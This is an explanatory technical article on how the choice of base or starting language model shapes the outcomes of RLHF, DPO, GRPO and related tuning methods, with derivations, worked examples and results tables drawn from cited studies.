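# How the choice of base language model affects the results of RLHF

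## What does it mean for a tuning result to depend on the base model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and researchers have since developed cheaper variants. All of these methods start from an existing model, and their results depend on what that model has already learned. The same training procedure can therefore improve one model a great deal and another only a little. Which of two procedures works better can also change from one model to another.

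### From raw text to a tuned model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers and code. Some developers add a second stage, mid-training, on a smaller and better selection of text, typically from a field such as mathematics or code (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, *Position*, 2025).

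After pretraining alone, a language model continues whatever text it is given. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, where "405B" means that the model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with calendar entries and a stray line about plant breeders' rights. A version with further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

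The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good answers to a collection of prompts. They wrap each exchange in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that separates the user's message from the reply.

Preference tuning then works from judgements about answers, which come from people or from another language model acting as judge. In the classic version, which OpenAI set out in its InstructGPT work of 2022, developers first build a reward model: a language model that they have adapted to give an answer a single numerical score, and trained to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The model under training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

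$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, *r* the reward and π the model under training. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which the run began. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from that copy, and β sets the price of moving. The starting point therefore appears inside the objective, besides supplying the initial weights.

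Several methods pursue this objective or a close variant of it:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the traditional reinforcement learning algorithm for the job, and it needs an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the extra network and scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no separate reward model: it trains on stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer over the rejected one, with both measured relative to the reference model.
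- SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, drops the reference model too and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers.
- KTO does without pairs and learns from single answers that carry a good or bad label.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is closely related to RLHF. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer, giving ten points if it is correct and zero otherwise. A reward model learns to estimate what people like and can score an answer on any subject, but a checker only works for tasks where a rule can determine whether the answer passes, such as a sum with a known result or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. RLVR uses no preference data, but some of the evidence about how the starting model affects tuning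 comes from it.

Tülu 3 starts from pretrained Llama 3.1 and applies SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The 8B model's average score on the developers' own set of benchmarks was 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Authors use "base model" loosely. Lambert and colleagues use it for the pretrained Llama 3.1 in their list of released checkpoints, but for their own SFT model when they discuss preference data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also uses the term for an SFT model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which has been through a large round of supervised training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, lists a row of results for Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a released chat model, under the heading "Base Model".

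Meng and colleagues use "base" in yet another way. In their "Base" experiments, they apply SFT to a pretrained model, using a public dataset, before comparing preference methods. Their "Instruct" experiments start from released chat models, and they acknowledge in a footnote that nobody outside the companies knows whether those models had received SFT alone or full RLHF.

Whether tuning starts from a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model can affect the results. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, describes small-scale trials of both. They ended up about level when later training mostly activated abilities the model already had, but the instruction-tuned version did better when training added new skills.

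From here on, *base model* means a language model after pretraining and before any instruction or preference tuning. *Starting model* means the checkpoint from which a tuning run begins, whether or not it has already been tuned. For the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, the base model is Llama 3.1 8B and the starting model is Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Two runs can have the same base model but different starting models.

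### What "the same recipe" can hold fixed

A recipe is everything in a tuning run except the starting model: the data, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces), the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the prompt format and the number of steps. Experimenters can copy the loss function and the number of steps exactly, but other parts tend to change with the model, whether the experimenter wants them to or not.

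Base models also differ in their tokenizers, which is easy to overlook. Each model family splits text into tokens with its own vocabulary, so the same answer may be 200 tokens long for one model and 230 for another. A token limit therefore cuts off long answers at different points. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its token count, so the tokenizer also affects the loss.

Chat templates also differ between models, and a base model may have none. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version. The base model had no template, so the researchers reworded their prompts as plain text for it to complete. They then ran the chat version again with matching wording to keep the comparison fair. Changing the template can change scores even when the model is the same. Lambert and colleagues ran an early version of their SFT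 on Llama 3.0 with five templates and got average scores from 51.6 to 53.0.

Base models are also hard to compare because their training answers can differ even when the prompts are the same. In the Instruct experiments of Meng and colleagues, each starting model wrote five answers to every prompt, and a separate ranking model picked the best and the worst as the training pair. Llama and Mistral thus trained on the same questions with different answers. Li similarly built preference pairs from the models' own attempts at the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. With PPO and GRPO, "the same data" can only mean the same prompts, because the model learns from what it writes during training. Earlier SFT makes the comparison harder still, because the maker of a released chat model may not disclose what kind of training it has already had, or how much.

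Experimenters also change some settings on purpose when they change the base model. The *RLHF Book* reports that developers have applied the Tülu 3 recipe successfully to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM. This is true if "recipe" means the general procedure, but if it means the exact settings and data, Tülu 3 had more than one recipe from the outset. Its developers used a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 334,302 pairs for the 70B model.

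They had some reason to use a lower rate at 70B. On an earlier 70B checkpoint with their best data, the rate they used at 8B gave an average of 71.1 and the lower rate gave 74.4. But with a different data mix, the higher rate did better, 72.7 to 71.2. A strict comparison, which uses the same settings for every model, can therefore handicap a model whose best settings are different. Retuning for each model avoids this but changes the recipe. Neither choice seems clearly right, and which one a study made matters a good deal.

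### Score, gain and ranking

"The result depends on the starting model" can mean that the final score, the gain over the untuned model, or the ranking of methods changes with the starting model, and these do not always change together.

In Li's DPO runs on GSM8K, the larger model had the higher final score but the smaller gain. The 0.5B model gained 14.4 points to finish at 34.0%, while the 7B model gained 8.0 points to finish at 83.9%. The larger model had less room to improve, though, and DPO removed about a third of its errors but under a fifth of the smaller model's. Whether tuning worked better on the small model therefore depends on whether one measures points gained or the share of errors removed. The setups also differed somewhat, since Li updated all the weights at 0.5B but only a small set of added weights at 7B, and tested the smaller model with no worked examples in the prompt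 and the larger one with eight.

A gain is also only as reliable as the untuned score it is measured against. Li's untuned 3B model scored 10.7% when the grading program required one exact answer format and 62.9% when it accepted other formats. Under the stricter grading, a tuning method could add many points by teaching the model the format without improving its arithmetic.

Chan and colleagues argue that a base model produces likely text, so its wrong answers aren't necessarily failed attempts to answer correctly. For example, textbooks contain wrong answers followed by an explanation of the mistake, and a model may reproduce that pattern. If Chan and colleagues are right, part of any gain over a base model comes from getting the model to try to answer correctly.

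The ranking of methods is a separate matter, and an invented example shows why. Suppose researchers try two methods on two starting models and get these scores:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 40 |
| Method B | 55 | 50 |

Averaged over the two methods, Model 1 scores 57.5 and Model 2 scores 45. This 12.5-point gap is the *main effect* of the starting model. Averaged over the two models, B scores 2.5 points higher than A, which is the main effect of the method. But A leads by 5 points on Model 1 and trails by 10 on Model 2. This 15-point change in the difference between the methods is an *interaction*.

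A large main effect of the base model does not imply an interaction between model and method. If B had scored 55 on Model 1 and 35 on Model 2, Model 2 would be far worse, but A would still lead by 5 points on both. Anyone choosing a method could then ignore the starting model. An interaction changes which method looks best only if it is large enough to change the sign of the difference between them. If B had scored 55 and 38, A's lead would shrink from 5 points on Model 1 to 2 on Model 2, but A would still be the better choice on both.

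Using gains instead of scores does not change the ranking of the methods or the interaction, provided that both methods start from the same checkpoint. A and B then have the same untuned score within each column, and it cancels when we subtract one method's result from the other's. The main effect of the starting model can change, because it compares columns whose untuned scores may differ. If Model 1 had scored 50 before tuning and Model 2 had scored 30, the average gains would be 7.5 and 15, and Model 2 would come out ahead. The interaction is calculated from four runs, so if each run has an independent random error of the same typical size, the error on the interaction is twice as large as on a single score. Lambert and colleagues repeated their 70B SFT run with three random seeds and got averages from 70.0 to 72.6, so an apparent interaction of a point or two between single runs could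 easily be chance.

A study that tests only one starting model can't show whether its result depends on that model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared the two algorithms on five preference datasets and found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. Both methods used the same data and started from the same 13B model, Tülu 2. The result is sound evidence about that model, but the difference between PPO and DPO could change with another.

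Comparing results across papers can be even more misleading. Suppose one team reports that method A scores 60 on Model 1, and another reports that method B scores 50 on Model 2. A reader may credit A with a ten-point advantage that it doesn't have on either model. Li complains that papers introducing new algorithms report results on different models, datasets and tests. Fixing such comparisons requires changing how the studies are designed.

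### The models that recur

Most published experiments use a handful of model families whose weights anyone can download. These are Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Mistral (Mistral AI), Gemma (Google) and OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI, which also produced Tülu). A model's name usually shows whether it is the base or the chat version. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), for instance, lists the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Google marks the chat version of gemma-2-9b with the suffix "it".

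Outsiders know much less about these models' pretraining data. OLMo is the exception, because its makers publish the corpus. Chan and colleagues searched it for deliberate demonstrations of bad reasoning and found examples, including a passage on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. The makers of the other four families release weights without the full corpora, so outsiders can't fully check whether those base models trained partly on the output of other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns of this possibility for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as relatively clean.

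Undisclosed pretraining data also makes it harder to explain why base models score differently after the same tuning. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the same SFT data and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 and Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, a sibling with extra mathematical pretraining, scored 56.4, so the extra pretraining is the natural explanation for the gap. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5, but it differs from the Qwen models in maker, architecture, tokenizer and, to an unknown extent, pretraining data. A researcher cannot tell from the score alone which of these differences was responsible.

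## Why does the starting model shape what preference tuning produces?

The starting model affects preference tuning in two main ways. Most methods penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, so the original probabilities carry over into the tuned model. In reinforcement learning, the starting model also generates the first answers that receive a reward, so if it almost never generates a good one, training has little to reinforce.

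### The penalty for moving away

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows how much of the reference model survives tuning. For a single prompt *x*, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the objective from the previous section, written as sums over every possible answer *y*, where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to *y*. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model.

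Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the solution as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In the optimal tuned model, an answer's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one.

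To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into J(π) cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π*.

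Dividing the solution for one answer, *a*, by the solution for another, *b*, removes Z(x):

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers earn the same reward, tuning leaves their relative probability unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives a bulleted answer and a plain one the same score. If the starting model was three times as likely to write the bulleted one, the tuned model will be too at the optimum. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can make the tuned model produce it. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so small that the result is the same in practice.

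### A worked example

Suppose that every answer is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0, and that β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of each good answer by exp(2), about 7.4, and leaves the weight of bad answers alone. If the starting model gives a good answer with probability *p*, the tuned model gives one with probability

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

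Suppose preference tuning multiplies the weight of good answers by 7.4 and leaves the weight of bad answers unchanged. If 20% of a model's answers are good before tuning, the weights become 1.48 for good answers and 0.80 for bad ones, so about 65% are good afterward. If 1% are good before tuning, the weights become 0.074 and 0.99, so about 7% are good afterward.

| Good answers before | Good answers after | Gain in points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
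|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| 20% | 65% | 45 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 97% | 17 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The odds of a good answer are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Tuning multiplies the odds by 7.4 in every row, which adds 2 to the log-odds. Measuring the gain in percentage points is therefore misleading, because it makes the recipe look over seven times as effective on the 20% model as on the 1% model, although the reward and the penalty were the same for both. Ratios are misleading in the other direction, since the 1% model's success rate rose about sevenfold and the 20% model's only about threefold.

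The KL penalty explains why the weaker model stops at 7%. Moving it from 1% to 65% would raise the average reward by 0.64 but add a penalty of 1.17. The 20% model reaches 65% with a penalty of only 0.24. To get the weaker model to 65%, a developer would have to lower β to about 0.19, which changes the training recipe.

### How DPO inherits the reference model

DPO depends on the reference model in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then replace each reward with the expression above, in terms of π* and π_ref. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss for one pair becomes

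$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where Δ_θ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer under the model being trained, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference model. DPO thus trains the model to prefer the right answer by more than the reference model did. It can satisfy that goal while the rejected answer is still the more likely of the two.

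Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026). In their example, with β = 1, the reference model made the rejected answer about 20 times as likely as the preferred one (Δ_ref = −3), and training has cut that to 2.7 times (Δ_θ = −1). The model still ranks the rejected answer higher, but DPO now gives the pair a training weight of only 0.12 out of a possible 1. A loss without the reference model would give it 0.73.

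The example exaggerates the effect at ordinary settings. Yuan and colleagues used a β of 0.01 or 0.1 in their DPO runs, and at 0.1 the same margins give a weight of 0.45. However, an answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so margins between long answers can be much larger than 3, and with a large enough margin the effect is again strong.

A reference model that favors the rejected answer could affect training on many pairs. Researchers checked how three versions of Llama-3-8B ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Even the version already tuned with SimPO gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Some of that may only reflect length, because longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities. Still, when the researchers replaced every negative Δ_ref (where the reference model favored the rejected answer) with zero and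 kept the same checkpoint, data and other settings, the share of test pairs that the tuned model ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. This suggests that the reference model had been keeping the tuned model from learning to rank some pairs correctly.

Developers still have reason to keep the reference model. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that alternatives without one did not beat DPO when the strength of DPO's penalty was well chosen.

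### Groups of answers that teach nothing

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. To get there by reinforcement learning, the model has to produce answers that earn different rewards. This is easiest to see in GRPO, which gives each answer in a group an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then has no effect on the model, apart from that of any KL penalty.

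The chance of an informative group follows from the success rate. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the number of correct answers in a group of size *G* as binomial, which assumes that each answer is an independent attempt with the same success probability *p*. The chance that a group contains at least one success and at least one failure is then

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight answers, about 83% of groups are informative when the model succeeds 20% of the time, and about 8% when it succeeds 1% of the time. The stronger model gets more than ten times as many informative groups from the same amount of sampling. The weaker model would need groups of about 178 answers to reach 83%. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has the same problem as one that succeeds 1% of the time, because nearly all its groups contain only correct answers.

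Two starting models with the same average success rate can produce different shares of informative groups. Suppose one model scores 20% overall because it solves half the prompts 40% of the time and never solves the rest. Only about 49% of its groups are informative, compared with 83% for a model that has a 20% chance on every prompt. The same GRPO recipe could then produce different gains from the two models, despite their identical benchmark scores.

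GRPO partly makes up for rare successes by giving them a larger advantage, but the model has to produce a success first. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that a correct answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), where *p* is the success rate. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1.

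A similar problem arises with reward models, even though they rarely give two answers exactly the same score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training slows when there is little variance in the rewards of the answers a model is likely to write. As this variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the model's success rate, so it is 0.16 at a 20% success rate and 0.0099 at 1%. Other things being equal, the minimum time is about 2.5 times as long for the weaker model, and the actual slowdown could be greater.

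Their experiments tested how much the spread of reward scores matters compared with accuracy. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against several reward functions, and used a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. A function that ranked answers perfectly but gave them very similar scores produced slower improvement than less accurate reward models with more widely spread scores. After one pass through the training prompts, improvement on the stand-in correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. There were only seven reward functions, and the researchers deliberately built one to be accurate but have little spread, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful in general. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner.

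The spread of scores depends on which answers the starting model writes, so different starting models can need different reward models. Razin and colleagues proved this using two good answers and two reward models, each of which rewards only one of the answers. If a starting model almost never writes the answer that a reward model rewards, nearly all its answers get the same score and it learns very slowly. It would learn quickly with the other reward model. When the researchers tried four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama-3.2 starting models, the one that led to the greatest improvement varied with the starting model.

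### Coverage

Theorists use the term *coverage* for how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This coefficient is the largest factor by which the best tuned model, π*, raises the probability of any answer. It is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the starting model to get a very good one by chance. In the earlier example, if β is 0.1, both models can in principle get above 99%. The coefficient is then about 5 for the model that starts at 20% and about 100 for the one that starts at 1%.

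Foster and colleagues show that a starting model with poor coverage need not require more human labels, but does require more computation. They prove this for a simplified class of models, in which training adjusts only a weighted sum of fixed features. An algorithm that deliberately looks for informative answers can learn from a modest number of reward judgements even if coverage is poor. But every algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling set by the maximum reward and β. Standard methods such as online DPO, which only sample from the current model, also need a number of reward judgements that grows in the same way.

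Their coefficient is very strict because it takes a maximum, so a single answer whose probability under the model is far too low can make it enormous. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a *coverage profile*. For a number *N*, this is the share of answers drawn from a target distribution whose probability under the model is at most 1/*N* of their target probability. If the profile at *N* = 100 is 5%, then 5% of answers drawn from the target are at least 100 times less likely under the model than under the target.

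Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best. They say its role in GRPO is less well understood, although researchers think some form of coverage is necessary there too. Computing the profile exactly requires knowing the target distribution, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is a measurable substitute.

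Their work also shows why cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining reduces, can be a misleading measure of pretraining quality, even though it is the standard one. It is an average over all the text, so it can improve while rare but important answers become less likely. In a small graph-reasoning task, the models' KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while their coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore pick a worse starting model.

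DPO also depends on the coverage of its stored data, because it doesn't write new answers during training. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO needs data that covers every answer the tuned model might give, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs coverage of models close to the reference. DPO's loss compares the trained model with the reference only on the stored answers, so it doesn't directly control the probabilities of other answers. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the stored answers as the reference. If that model isn't available, they first train the reference on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. When researchers apply one public preference dataset to several starting models, the mismatch will usually be greater for some than for others.

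However, coverage may not fully explain DPO's weaknesses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports that training on fresh answers still beat training on stored ones when both used the same DPO loss and penalty.

### Changing the starting probability directly

Most comparisons of starting models can't isolate the effect of coverage, because the models differ in many other ways. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to change coverage alone. They used fine-tuning to make a target behaviour more or less likely, then ran the same reinforcement learning on each fine-tuned version.

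The first target was a misspelt line from *Forrest Gump* about a box of chocolates. The researchers made one version of the model more likely to produce the line by training it on a mixture of 20% this line and 80% other film quotes. They made another version less likely to produce it by training in the opposite direction, and left a third unmodified. In the main runs, an answer earned a reward only if it contained the exact line, with a deduction for extra text. The table shows how often each version produced the line in 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

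| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every version whose probability of producing the line had been raised learned it, and no version that began at 0.00% did. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, failed completely without modification, so size did not help when the model never produced the line. Unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. The paper says that unmodified Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but its table shows a rise from 0.48% to 10.0%, which is better described as slow learning.

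The second target was 117, the correct answer to a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released chat model. The version with a raised probability of giving that answer went from 26.6% to 85.9%, the unmodified version went from 3.9% to 10.2%, and the version with a lowered probability stayed at zero.

The researchers then gave partial credit, so that a model had something to learn from before it produced a complete success. For the film quote, the reward measured how close the output was to the target in spelling. For the maths problem, another language model checked for five steps of the solution and gave more credit for the later ones. Unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% on the quote, up from 10.0% with the all-or-nothing reward, and the unmodified chat model reached 92.2% on the maths problem. However, unmodified Qwen3-8B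 still never produced the quote, and Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0%.

Clay and colleagues changed the starting probability within each model, so their results are good evidence that it can decide whether training works. But it can't be the only factor. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the quote and reached 99.9%, while the chat model began at 3.9% on the maths problem and reached only 10.2% with the same kind of reward. The tasks and models differed, so we can't tell why from this experiment.

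Fine-tuning the model away from an answer may also have damaged related abilities as well as lowering that answer's probability, which might be why the lowered version never solved the maths problem even with partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it was relearning the intermediate steps. But the scoring rule also gave 0.6 for the near miss 118, so the model may have learned to give that answer instead. The researchers trained and tested on a single problem, so the 92.2% shows that the model could learn one solution with help, but it is little evidence of general mathematical ability.

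### Where the formula fails

If the reward and β were the same, the exp(reward/β) formula would give every version in the table the same shift in log-odds. But unmodified Qwen2-7B gained about 10, while unmodified Qwen2-1.5B gained about 0.8. A shortage of successful answers can probably explain this gap, which is too large to come from the slight change that the length deduction makes to the reward.

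One reason for such gaps is that training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly run reinforcement learning for only a few passes through the prompts, partly because longer training on an imperfect reward model can make the answers worse. In their main experiments, they stopped after six passes. A model that learns slowly will look much worse than the formula predicts, even if it would have caught up with more training.

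Some runs have no KL penalty. In practice the starting model still matters a great deal in these runs, because training learns from answers the model generates. The formula doesn't capture this effect. As β approaches zero, it puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. Any starting model that gave those answers some probability would then reach the maximum reward, and the choice of starting model would affect only which of the equally good answers it preferred.

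*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In its main proofs, the base model's only role is to write the answers. If it gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of reward checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α, so a model that starts at 1% needs about 20 times as many as one that starts at 20%. If it does no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking each token as the model writes it removes the exponential growth, which fits the gains that Clay and colleagues got from partial credit. The proofs assume one correct answer per prompt and a network in which only the last layer learns, so the exact rates may not hold for real models.

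GRPO departs from the formula even with a KL penalty, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh shows that this changes the shift in log-odds from 1/β to approximately 1/(β × standard deviation), and the standard deviation is small when successes are rare. With β at 0.5, the first round of an idealised GRPO would raise the log-odds of the 20% model by 5 and those of the 1% model by about 20, and both would end up close to 100% success. That calculation assumes that GRPO knows the exact success rate and optimises perfectly in each round. In practice, if the 1% model samples eight answers, it usually gets none right.

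Standardising also discards information about the size of the reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when there are only two possible answers, GRPO considers which has the higher reward but not how much higher it is. The formula would favour the better answer more strongly as the gap grew. GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change a probability, adds another bias.

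When a tuned model does badly, it helps to know whether the penalty or a lack of successful answers limited it. If the penalty is responsible, longer training won't help, but a lower β will. If the model rarely produces a good answer, lowering β will do little, and the developer needs larger groups, partial credit, easier prompts or more supervised fine-tuning first. Comparing final scores can't distinguish between these cases, but tracking the share of informative groups during training can help.

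## How far do results move when only the starting model changes?

Results can vary widely. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, ran ordinary DPO from four starting models, and the gain on the same chat test ranged from 4 to 21 percentage points. However, they also changed the preference data for some of the models, as many such studies do, so the starting model may not explain the whole range. Another finding barely changed when researchers switched to a different starting model.

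### Model size

The early evidence was about model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied RLHF to language models of several sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They tested the models on seven benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) and TriviaQA. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average accuracy of the smaller models, which the researchers called a severe "alignment tax", and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. With worked examples in the prompt, the two large models did about as well after RLHF as before it.

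This difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that RLHF did not add much knowledge to the large models. If RLHF mainly taught them what sort of answer to give, it would help only when the prompt had no worked examples, because worked examples show the same thing.

The small models probably learned from the reward but lost other abilities along the way. In all of the RLHF runs, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, and models of various sizes, all trained against 52B reward models, gave similar results.

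Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. This is a concern for most of the evidence that follows, which comes from models under 10B. But the size at which a model pays the tax does not seem to be fixed. In a preliminary experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* applied DPO to two of Meta's chat models, using the same preference data for both:

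| Starting model | Untuned | After DPO | Gain | After SFT on the preferred answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 59.0 | +1.2 | 54.0 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 64.5 | +0.6 | 56.1 | −7.8 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. Neither model's average fell under DPO, and the smaller model gained slightly more, as in Li's GSM8K runs, although a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. SFT had a much larger effect. The researchers had removed strong models' answers from the data, so SFT taught both models to imitate weaker models' answers, and the 8B model could lose more because it started out stronger.

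These results don't contradict the earlier ones. Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a prior supervised stage, whereas the Llama models had already been through Meta's chat training. Still, the Llama results show that a low parameter count alone does not mean preference tuning will lower a model's benchmark scores.

### Base models and their chat versions

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) provides the best evidence on whether tuning should start from a base model or a chat model. It compares two 7B base models, LLaMA-1 and Mistral-7B, with a chat version of each, Vicuna v1.3 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. It trains each model with either SFT or DPO for 700 steps, updating only a small set of added weights. All four models use the same stored data, and each method has a single set of hyperparameters. Apart from the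 chat templates, this comes close to changing only the starting model.

The researchers used two datasets: HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues had collected, and BeaverTails, whose harmless answers are more informative. They trained separately on the helpful and harmless parts of each dataset. The table gives the results for the helpful part of BeaverTails on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions on which a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

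| Starting model | Win rate after SFT | Win rate after DPO | DPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 4.0% | 2.9% | −1.1 |
| Vicuna v1.3 (chat) | 8.8% | 11.9% | +3.1 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 7.1% | 3.6% | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (chat) | 8.1% | 15.3% | +7.2 |

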